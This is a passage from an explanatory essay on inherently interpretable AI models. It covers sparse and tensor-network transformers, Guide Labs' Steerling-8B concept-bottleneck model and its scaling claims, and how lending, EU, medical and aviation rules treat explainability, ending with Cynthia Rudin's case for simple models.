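### Bridges and cheaper alternatives

Even if developers won't run sparse models, they might still use them to study ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate between the two at each stage of the calculation. During training, they also ran hybrids that began the calculation in one model and finished it in the other, and penalised differences between the hybrids' predictions and the ordinary model's.

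The researchers then found a channel in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark. They changed its value from double to single and sent the change across a bridge to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the text with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect.

These results are preliminary and come from models with only four layers. Bridges also do not restrict the ordinary model, so they are a form of post hoc interpretability, and the sparse model may not match everything the ordinary one does. Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by building a bridged model for a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

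Since then, other researchers have found cheaper ways to get sparse connections from an existing model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a table of weights W with two sparse tables whose product is nearly the same:

W ≈ A × B.

Each unit between A and B has only a few connections on either side, so researchers can trace it much like a neuron in a sparse model. The method used less than 1% as much data as the alternatives Yan and colleagues trained for comparison. They replaced only one table in a model with 27 billion weights. The largest model in which they replaced all the main tables was the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019.

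In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) restrict the model itself, but only after its normal training. They continued to train a model with 7 billion weights while penalising attention between tokens. The resulting model used only 0.44% of the possible connections between tokens, while its loss rose slightly, from 2.25 to 2.29. Across the models they tested, circuits had up to 100 times fewer edges. This is the best evidence here that a fairly large model can be restricted with little increase in loss. But the method simplifies only how information moves between tokens, and does not address any superposition in the neurons.

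Ordinary neurons may also be less of a problem than researchers had assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that circuits traced through ordinary neurons are as sparse as those traced through the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are extra models trained to separate a network's mixed concepts. That would weaken the case for restricting a model, although it doesn't show that ordinary circuits are as small as those in OpenAI's sparse models.

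### Tensor-network transformers

A tensor-network transformer keeps its connections but limits the kinds of arithmetic it can do. Suppose that an ordinary neuron receives two numbers, a and b. It might calculate 2a + b and output the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. The effect of a then depends on b, because a small change in a makes no difference while the total is negative. A "bilinear" layer multiplies two totals together instead, for example

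(2a + b)(a − 3b) = 2a² − 5ab − 3b².

Now the combined effect of a and b is always −5ab, and anyone can calculate that from the weights without running the model. If every layer only multiplies and adds, the network becomes one long formula of this kind. Researchers can store its coefficients in a tensor, a table with any number of dimensions, and analyse it with standard linear algebra. Logan Riggs and other researchers have used this approach to calculate from the weights alone how similarly two networks behave across all inputs.

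*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* reports that bilinear layers perform competitively with ordinary ones. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs also replaced the usual form of attention. He trained four models with about 500 million weights each on text from the web. The tensor version needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss, and nearly all of the difference came from the new form of attention.

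Riggs's own estimate of the change in running time is wider, from 15% more at worst to 10% less at best. The new attention had about 10% more weights, and it ran much more slowly because it lacked the specialised code that ordinary attention uses. Riggs assumed that equally good code would make the speeds equal. The tensor versions also did much worse in smaller models, perhaps because he had started from settings tuned for ordinary attention. The new attention is less expressive, and nobody has shown how it performs in a frontier model. Riggs thinks people could still buy models that use it for narrow tasks where mistakes are expensive.

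Even so, the 15% overhead is tiny beside the 100-fold or more for weight-sparse models, though tensor networks have so far given researchers less understanding. Each bilinear layer can double the number of inputs multiplied together in a single term, so after ten layers a term may combine 1,024 of them. Such a formula is too complex for people to read, although they can still calculate with it. Riggs acknowledges that tensor networks have not solved interpretability, because researchers still don't know how to define a feature, a circuit or a simple explanation precisely enough to look for one. He expects that training a model to meet such definitions, once they exist, would further reduce its capability to some extent.

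## AI models that answer through named concepts

OpenAI's sparse models form their own concepts during training, and people then have to work out what those concepts are. A developer can instead choose the concepts first and train the network to use them. The most ambitious attempt at this in a language model is Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

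A concept bottleneck is a layer of concepts that people have named, between a network's input and its output. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 for classification models. The first part of the network estimates how strongly each concept is present in the input, and the second part calculates the answer from those estimates alone. A model that identifies birds might estimate "red breast" and "short beak" and then answer "robin".

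Each training example needs concept labels as well as the right answer, and training reduces two errors at once:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × concept loss.

The prediction loss measures how wrong the answer is, the concept loss measures how far the estimated concepts are from their labels, and λ sets the balance between them. If the second part of the model only adds up weighted concepts, anyone can see how much each one contributed to an answer.

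But the prediction loss rewards any useful information in the concept values, whether or not the names describe it. Suppose a model gives "sports" a value of 0.9 in text about a men's team and 0.8 in text about a women's team. Both values correctly indicate sports, but a later layer can use the difference to choose between "he" and "she". Researchers call this leakage. Guide Labs' technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, uses a similar example to show why leakage is hard to notice. Changing the value still has exactly the effect the arithmetic predicts, even though the name "sports" no longer covers everything the value means.

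Koh and colleagues' remedy was to train the two parts separately and give the second part the correct labels. This limits leakage, but the second part never learns to handle the first part's mistakes. A strict bottleneck also discards any information not covered by the listed concepts. The 2026 survey by Gao and colleagues, who are not the OpenAI team of the same name, describes hybrid designs that carry this information through a side channel. The side channel recovers accuracy, but it also lets information reach the answer without passing through a named concept.

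### How Steerling-8B works

Steerling-8B is a hybrid of this kind. It has 8.4 billion weights, according to Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, a developer's account of running it. It is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens. Because its training included so many hidden tokens, researchers can hide part of a prompt and measure the effect without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

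Guide Labs used AI to build a list of concepts for labeling its training text, because no existing list was large enough. Mistral Small, an AI model, generated about 500 million tags for 44 million passages. Software then grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. Almost all are topics. About 80 describe tone, 38 refer to demographic groups, and only 8 concern alignment. A smaller AI model used the list to label 11 billion passages.

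These labels are imperfect. When Mistral Small graded the smaller model's labels on new text, they averaged 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. In a human study, eight people rated how well different names fitted the typical words of 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The AI's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. The study covered only 0.1% of the concepts on the list.

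At each position in the text, the last layer of the transformer produces 4,096 numbers, called the hidden state. An ordinary model calculates every token's score directly from these numbers. Steerling-8B first splits the hidden state h into three parts:

h = k + u + r.

Here k comes from the named concepts and u from 101,196 "unknown" concepts that the model learned on its own. The residual, r, is whatever remains. Each concept has its own learned pattern of numbers, which the model multiplies by an activation between 0 and 1. At most 32 named and 128 unknown concepts can be active at one position.

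Besides the two losses of an ordinary bottleneck, one loss trains the unknown part to reproduce what the named part leaves out, and another penalises overlap between the two parts. Training also randomly removes some of the residual so that the model doesn't rely on it too much.

To limit leakage, Guide Labs at first replaced the model's own estimates of the named concepts with the correct labels, and later did so half the time. When it phased this out in a smaller test model, the match between the concepts and their names stalled at about 2.6 out of 5 instead of reaching 3.7. Guide Labs still had to phase out the labels in the last stage of training, because a finished model has to work without them. Steerling-8B scored 3.77 at the end. None of Guide Labs' four measures of interpretability tests directly for leakage.

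### One score, taken apart

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, (3, 1), and the score for the word "risk" is the first number plus twice the second. The score is then 3 + 2 × 1 = 5.

| Part | Activation × pattern | Part of the hidden state | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Investing" (named) | 0.9 × (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 1.8 |
| "Danger" (named) | 0.4 × (0, 1) | (0, 0.4) | 0.8 |
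| An unknown concept | 0.5 × (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| Residual | What is left | (0.7, 0.1) | 0.9 |
| Total | | (3, 1) | 5.0 |

If someone removes "Danger" and leaves the other parts alone, the score falls by exactly 0.8. Most post hoc methods only estimate such effects.

The parts would add up exactly for any list of concepts, even a useless one, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. Guide Labs acknowledges that if the model's answers depend mostly on the residual, the result is "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". Unless someone edits one of the parts, they add up to the original hidden state, so removing the whole concept module from the finished model would not change its answers. The module matters because it shaped the hidden state during training, and because people can use it to make edits.

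The sum also describes only the last step. It can show that "Danger" raised the score for "risk", but not how the 32 layers before it determined that danger was relevant. Guide Labs doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model. OpenAI explained every step of its string-closing circuit, but that circuit does only one tiny task.

### What Steerling-8B gives up

Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The second column below leaves out the two mathematics tests.

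| Model | Average of seven tests | Average of the five other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 71.1 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 76.9 |

The six models average 57.8. Steerling-8B scores about 6 points, or 11%, below that average and 23% below the best model. It beats LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek overall only because of its mathematics scores. Guide Labs added mathematical text in the last stage of training, which raised Steerling-8B's score on school word problems from 14 to 44.

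The 11% loss can't be attributed to interpretability alone, because the models differ in too many other ways. Steerling-8B was trained with less computation and on different text, and all but one of the other models predict tokens in order. Guide Labs also hid too many tokens late in the main training run, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak before the last stage restored it. The loss caused by the concepts may be more or less than 11%.

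The extra computation was modest. The concept module accounts for 4% of the model's weights. The comparison with other models doesn't seem to include the computation used for labelling. By the usual estimate of two operations per weight per token, labelling 1.5 trillion tokens with a model of 0.6 billion weights takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 2% of what training took. By contrast, weight-sparse transformers need at least 100 times as much computation as ordinary models.

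Guide Labs limited the loss in performance partly by relaxing the restriction. Its earlier *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a design with no residual, in which only named and unknown concepts reach the output. Guide Labs tested this design on models with about 1.5 billion weights. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings, the version with a residual scored 36% and the version without one scored 31%. Guessing would score 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing.

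The residual is like TypeScript's `any`, which also makes a restriction practical by letting programmers avoid it in places. But programmers choose where to use `any`, while the residual can contribute to every token Steerling-8B generates.

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several tests. The two results are compatible because the model could use the residual during training and had also trained with parts of it missing.

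### Does the penalty grow with scale?

Guide Labs' most important claim is that adding the concepts has a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with scale, so the penalty does not grow. If that is right, a developer could build a much larger interpretable model without falling further behind conventional models. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) also reports that larger models separate their concepts more cleanly, and that more training text makes the concepts match their names more closely.

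To test the effect on performance, the company trained small next-token models and small diffusion models, with and without the concept module. For each kind it fitted a curve of the form

loss = a × C^(−b),

where C is the amount of computation and a larger b means that the loss falls faster. It also fitted a second curve with a floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited computation and data.

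| Kind of model | b without concepts | b with concepts | Floor without concepts | Floor with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.060 | 0.070 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) | 1.19 (0.61 to 1.36) |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 0.072 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) | 1.94 (1.00 to 2.10) |

The ranges in brackets are 90% confidence intervals.

In Guide Labs' experiments, the largest computation budget was 17 times the smallest for models without concepts and 31 times for models with concepts. Guide Labs describes the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000), but the range is that wide only if it includes Steerling-8B, which used about 760 times as much computation as the largest models without concepts.

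The word "fixed" is also misleading, because it refers to the change in b and not to the gap in loss. For next-token models, dividing the curve with concepts by the curve without them gives a ratio proportional to

C^(−0.070) / C^(−0.060) = C^(−0.010).

Each thousandfold increase in computation lowers this ratio by about 7%, or by about 12% for diffusion models. Taken literally, the curves show a shrinking penalty, and the models with concepts would eventually become better.

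Guide Labs doesn't claim this, and explains why the curves are probably too steep. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so the concept module makes up about 89% of the weights in the smallest one. Small models therefore do badly for their size, which makes performance seem to improve faster with size than it does. The same distortion could hide a penalty that grows with model size.

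Both fitted floors fall by about 0.7 when concepts are added, even though they should depend mainly on how unpredictable the text is. This suggests that results from the small models can't show what happens at large scale. The figures for how fast the best size of a diffusion model grows with computation are also inconsistent, with no explanation given. The exponent is 0.632 without concepts. With concepts, it is 0.503 in the tables but 0.686 in the text of an appendix, so it isn't clear whether adding concepts lowers or raises it.

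Guide Labs then used the small diffusion models to predict Steerling-8B's loss. It predicted 2.61 and measured 2.72, so the model gave the correct tokens roughly 10% less probability than expected. That is a good prediction for a roughly 250-fold increase in computation. But it tests only the curve for models with concepts, and measuring the penalty for using concepts also requires the curve for models without them.

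Guide Labs reports no comparison with an 8-billion-weight model trained in the same way without concepts. The main training run took about 161,000 hours of GPU time, so a second one would have nearly doubled the bill. For now, the company's claim is a plausible extrapolation from small models. It may still be right, because the concept module's share of the weights shrinks as models grow, and Guide Labs expects it to be below 1% in frontier models.

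### How much the named concepts carry

Guide Labs measures how much the model uses its concepts with a figure called concept contribution. It takes the size of each part's contribution to a score, ignoring plus and minus signs, and calculates

(named + unknown) / (named + unknown + residual).

Steerling-8B averages 0.876. This figure counts unknown concepts as well as named ones, so it does not mean that named concepts explain 88% of each prediction.

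In the example with the word "risk", the named concepts contributed 2.6, the unknown concept 1.5 and the residual 0.9. The concept contribution counts both the named and unknown concepts, so it is 4.1/5, or 0.82, although the named concepts account for only 0.52. If the named concepts had contributed 0.1 and the unknown concept 4.0, the concept contribution would still be 0.82.

Guide Labs does not report the two parts separately, so the named concepts' share could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 0.876. There is reason to suspect that the unknown concepts contribute a lot. There are three times as many of them as named concepts, and four times as many can be active at once. Training also makes them fill in whatever the named concepts miss, so the total could stay high even if the named concepts explained little.

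In one published example, Steerling-8B was asked whether to put all of one's savings into a single stock. It answered that this was risky and recommended diversifying. The five concepts listed as contributing most to one passage include "Risk and Danger" at 0.017 and "Investing and Capital Markets" at 0.011, and the five add up to 0.052. Guide Labs doesn't give the units, but if these are shares of the total, the five account for about 5% of it.

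People can study the unknown concepts and try to name them. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents 50 of them. But naming a concept after training is post hoc interpretability, and the name may not describe how the model uses the concept. For a customer who wants to know why the model gave an answer, the named concepts' share matters much more than the combined figure.

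### Steering and outside checks

The best evidence that the named concepts affect the model comes from steering, which means adding a concept's pattern to the hidden state as the model writes. Guide Labs steered the model towards 72 randomly chosen concepts and had Mistral Small give the text two grades from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two grades, which is low if either is low.

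| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, before the last training stage | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt, before the last stage | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before the last stage | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the last stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering clearly works, but it makes the text worse, and its combined score is no better than that of describing the concept in the prompt. Before the last stage, about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. Guide Labs then trained the model specifically to respond to steering. The results therefore show that the model responds to strong steering, which is weaker than showing that it relies on the concepts without steering.

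The grades are also less independent than they look, because Mistral Small wrote the original tags and the concept names, then graded both the steering and the match between concepts and names. If it applies a concept in an unusual way, it may give Steerling-8B higher grades for doing the same.

*Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the release of the same name, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts don't drive its decisions. The design partly addresses this objection, because each named concept adds a known amount to every score. But those amounts may be small, a concept's value may carry information that its name doesn't describe, and the earlier layers may have reached the decision in some other way.

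Guide Labs has a commercial interest in these results. In June 2026 it opened Clarity, a platform that runs on Steerling-8B, to invited users. No independent evaluation of its main claims seems to have appeared, but the company has published the model's weights, which makes one possible. Classmethod says the model needs only about 18 GB of graphics memory. An outside researcher could therefore measure the separate share of the named concepts without training anything. Testing the claim about scale would take far more computation.

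### Concepts that nobody labelled

The Prototype Transformer replaces attention with a set of learned patterns called prototypes, which carry information forward from earlier in the text, some for longer than others. During training, some prototypes come to represent concepts that people can name, such as "woman", without anyone labelling those concepts for the model.

This restriction could even reduce computation. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work, whereas with prototypes the work only doubles. The Prototype Transformer also scales well compared with other designs and does well on GLUE, a standard set of language tests. But a particular prototype may not have a clear meaning, and the concept someone cares about may not get a prototype of its own.

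Gao and colleagues sort interpretable language models into five types of design.

| Type | How it makes a model easier to understand | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Uses operations whose mathematical meaning is clear | Models that add up a separate curve for each input | Less expressive and harder to train |
| Concept alignment | Ties internal values to human concepts | Concept bottlenecks | May need labels and limit what the model can represent |
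| Representational decomposability | Separates different meanings into different parts of the hidden state | Backpack models, which add up separate senses of each word | Hard to enforce without many labels |
| Explicit modularization | Sends each input to a few specialised modules | Mixture-of-experts models | Complicated to train |
| Latent sparsity induction | Encourages most connections or neurons to be inactive | Weight-sparse transformers | Harder to train, and may be less expressive |

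The survey covers work only up to late 2025, so it does not include Steerling-8B. Under the survey's definitions, Steerling-8B belongs mainly to concept alignment, because it is a hybrid bottleneck with a side channel for the unknown concepts and the residual. It also partly fits representational decomposability, since one of its losses keeps the named and unknown parts separate. The Prototype Transformer probably fits representational decomposability best, because its prototypes carry information in parallel channels and nobody chooses their meanings.

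Mixture-of-experts is the one type that developers of large models already use widely, and they adopted it mainly to make models larger without a matching rise in computation. Its modules usually divide the work to balance the load, and that division may not make sense to a person. Gao and colleagues describe newer versions designed to have readable modules. They note that researchers have tested most interpretable designs only at small or moderate scale.

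## Who asks for interpretable AI today

Laws and buyers that call for "explainable" AI usually require much less than OpenAI's sparse models or Steerling-8B are designed to provide. In bank lending, for example, the word covers three demands. A rejected applicant may want a reason for the decision, such as having too much debt. A bank examiner may want an audit showing how well the system works across all applicants. Some people want a model that is understandable throughout, so that anyone can follow how it scores any application.

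A model can be simple enough to understand and still be kept secret or work badly. Epic, which makes hospital record systems, sold hospitals a warning model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model was a logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted inputs, but Epic kept the formula secret. In a 2021 study, University of Michigan researchers tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Publishing the formula would have made the model understandable, but testing was needed to show that it worked badly.

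| Rule | Reason for a decision | Audit of the system | Understandable throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Required | Not part of this duty | Not required |
| US guidance on banks' models | Not covered | Advised | Not required |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required for many decisions | Required, often by the developer itself | Not required |
| US medical device rules | Not generally required | Required | Not required |
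| Aircraft certification | Not generally required | Required | Not stated, but the usual evidence depends on it |

### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and must include every principal one. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, points out that a notice can't just state that the applicant's score was too low. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan.

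The commentary allows several ways to choose the reasons. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. Here is an invented example.

| Factor | Applicant | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Existing debt | 22 | 25 | 3 |
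| Income | 30 | 28 | None |

The lender would give payment history and length of residence as the main reasons. These are easy to identify because the total is a simple sum. In a more complex model, factors can interact, and the reasons then depend on the method used to find them. Suppose a model deducts 10 points only from applicants who have both high debt and a new job. For an applicant with both, removing either factor restores all 10 points, so each seems responsible for the full deduction. Adding either factor to an applicant with neither changes nothing, so each seems to have no effect. Shapley values, a popular post hoc method, average over the possible orders of adding the two factors and attribute 5 points of the deduction to each.

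Lenders can use complex models despite this ambiguity. Upstart, an American lending company, reports that its models use more than 2,500 variables, and it must still give rejected applicants reasons. The CFPB's *Innovation spotlight providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models*, a since-archived post, described the rules as flexible and said the agency expected industry to develop more tools for explaining complex models. The law therefore creates demand for post hoc explanations as well as simple models.

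The CFPB became stricter in 2022, when it warned lenders not to use a model so complex that they could not give specific and accurate reasons. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) added that lenders using AI could not rely on the list of reasons in the agency's sample form if the real reason was not on it.

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both documents, along with 65 others. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, from America's Credit Unions, reports that the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". *Federal Agency Interpretation*, from NCLC, a legal centre that represents consumers, notes that the agency did not dispute anything in the guidance. The duty to give accurate reasons still applies because it comes from the Act and its regulation.

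The CFPB amended Regulation B itself in April 2026, but Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) does not list the duty to give reasons among the three main changes. The most important change, in force since July 21, removed the regulation's support for claims that a neutral-looking lending policy harms a protected group. Lenders now have less reason to check their models for such harm. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes a lawsuit that seeks to overturn the rule.

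States and bank supervisors are still scrutinizing automated lending. Colorado has adopted AI rules that cover loan servicing and debt collection and specify when a company can refuse a consumer's request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can be proxies for unfair lending practices. A human reviewer or a test for proxies may help a borrower, but neither requires a model that people can fully understand.

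Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, interprets the law more strictly in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He writes that for some uses the opacity of AI models is "literally a legal blocker", and gives mortgage assessment as an example. He is right if a lender wants a large language model to make the decision and can't find out which factors it used. But a lender that can reliably identify the main factors can comply with the law without understanding the rest of the model.

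### What bank examiners want

US bank supervisors are more concerned with audits. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, advises banks to have independent experts challenge a model's design, compare its predictions with what later happens, and keep monitoring it. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

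For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance suggests alternatives such as "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". A bank could therefore benchmark a model against others without making it interpretable. The same applies to models from outside suppliers, who may not reveal their code, data or methods. The bank should still learn about the model's design and check that it remains accurate.

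This creates only weak demand for interpretable models, because the guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, so it doesn't cover language models like Steerling-8B. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about such systems, which may lead to further guidance.

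### Transparency in European law

The EU AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it properly. The developer must supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits, and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. Other articles require technical documentation, automatic event logging and human oversight. A developer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

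Article 86 gives people the right to ask for a clear explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act therefore covers both reasons for decisions and audits, but a developer can meet its transparency duties with good documentation and post hoc tools, because Article 13 doesn't require that people be able to follow the whole computation.

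The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys. A company considering an interpretable model to meet these duties now has more time to wait for cheaper post hoc tools.

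European data protection law already gives people a right to information about some automated decisions. An Austrian woman was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, and a company could find that out by changing the inputs of an opaque model and running it again. Giving her only a complicated formula would not be enough, even if the company's model was fully open.

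### Medicine and aviation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medical devices mainly on evidence that they are safe and work as intended. It has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them for radiology, and many rely on neural networks that nobody can fully interpret.

US law rewards explanation in one situation. Software that advises doctors can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. A company that meets the conditions saves the time and expense of seeking FDA approval. But the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so it gives radiology companies no incentive to make their software explain its results.

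Aviation regulators come closest to wanting a system that people understand throughout. The aviation software standard DO-178C assumes that engineers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain that engineers show software meets its safety requirements largely by understanding how it works in every circumstance. Such understanding is rarely possible for behaviour that a neural network has learned.

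The US regulator certifies whole aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of them. A manufacturer may therefore be able to use an opaque component if something else makes it safe. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards, which are simple components that check a system while it runs. For example, a guard could block any command that would take an aircraft outside its safe range of speeds. Engineers would then need to understand the guard thoroughly, but not the AI it checks. This is probably much cheaper than making the AI itself interpretable, if a simple rule can define what is safe.

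Bloomfield and Rushby also report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify its software against its requirements. The failures came from earlier mistakes, such as overlooking a hazard. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the designers had not dealt properly with the danger of a single faulty sensor. An interpretable model would not by itself prevent this kind of mistake.

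Europe's aviation safety agency distinguished two needs in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. Engineers and accident investigators need to understand why a system behaved as it did, while pilots need explanations they can use in the cockpit. A complete account of the network's arithmetic would not help a pilot who has seconds to react.

### Cynthia Rudin's case for simple models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for the third demand in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She wants developers to use models that are interpretable by design for decisions about matters such as bail, loans and medical treatment. Her main objection to post hoc explanations is that they can't be completely faithful to the black box model they explain. If an explanation always matched the model, people could use the explanation and discard the model.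 If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the people affected can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases.

Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Her argument is that a dataset often allows many models with nearly the same accuracy, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. She gives an example from criminal justice. A short list of rules predicts that someone will be arrested again if the person is

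- male and aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- of any age with more than three earlier offences.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that courts in several US states have used. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid similarly found in 2018 that a formula using only age and number of earlier convictions was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

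Rudin blames incentives for the fact that organisations still buy opaque models. A company can charge for a secret formula but not easily for three rules that anyone can copy, and the people harmed by the formula are not the company's customers. She proposes that governments ban opaque models from some high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her milder alternative would require anyone selling an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

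### Does simplicity reduce accuracy?

Most of the evidence concerns tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, with meaningful columns such as age or income. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied about 14,000 pneumonia patients in 2015, using a model of the form

score = f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(asthma) + …

Each function is a curve that a doctor can look at, and the model can also include a few terms that combine two factors. In pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the interpretable model gave the patient who died a higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 85% for two opaque methods and 84% for logistic regression.

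The curves also showed that the model treated asthma as lowering the risk of dying from pneumonia. It had learned this mistake because the hospitals had given patients with asthma more intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have endangered those patients. Because the asthma term was separate, doctors could see it and remove it. An opaque model trained on the same data could learn the same pattern without anyone noticing.

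Larger comparisons have mixed results, but mostly show small differences. A 2019 review by Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues collected 282 comparisons between logistic regression and more complex methods in medicine. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the complex methods were no better on average. They did better only in the other comparisons, so bias may explain much of their apparent advantage. Sven Kruschel and colleagues tested models like Caruana's on 20 datasets and concluded in 2025 that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

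Other results count against Rudin. Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight credit datasets in 2015 and found that several complex ones predicted defaults better than logistic regression, the industry's usual choice. TabArena, a 2025 benchmark with 51 datasets, ranks an improved version of Caruana's model behind the best opaque methods.

Even a small difference in accuracy can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a lender makes 100,000 loans a year and loses $10,000 on each default. If an opaque model prevents two more defaults per 1,000 loans than an interpretable one, it saves $2 million a year. A lender would need a legal or commercial incentive to give that up, and the current duty to give reasons may not be enough.

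Simple models may also help their users less than Rudin expects. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which about 3,800 people used models to estimate apartment prices. People shown a simple, visible formula were better at predicting its output. But they were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, perhaps because the extra detail distracted them. The participants were not experts, unlike the doctors who could recognise the asthma problem.

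Rudin's argument is strong for tabular data, where developers should at least try an interpretable model first. It is much weaker for language models. Text has no short list of meaningful columns, and Steerling-8B scored below the average of comparable conventional models, though its concepts may not be the only reason.

### What banks and hospitals use

Many lenders still use scorecards, which add up points and are interpretable by design. Banks adopted them long before modern AI because they were cheap, worked well and made it easy to give reasons for their decisions. Opaque models are now common in finance too. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed about 120 British financial firms in 2024 and found that 75% used AI. Of those, 81% used some method to explain it. The most common methods were measures of each input's importance (72%) and Shapley values (64%), both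 of which can be applied to opaque models. Only 34% of firms reported a complete understanding of the AI they used, while 46% reported a partial one, largely because other companies had supplied the models.

Doctors have also long used simple point scores, for example to estimate the risk of a stroke. Rudin helped develop a newer score, 2HELPS2B, which is simple enough for doctors to memorise. It estimates the risk of seizures in very ill patients from six features of their brain activity and medical history. Its developers reported that it shortened brain monitoring by 64% per patient at two American hospitals, allowing them to monitor 2.8 times as many patients and save $6.1 million in a year. The hospitals benefited directly from using a simple model, and no rule required them to use one.

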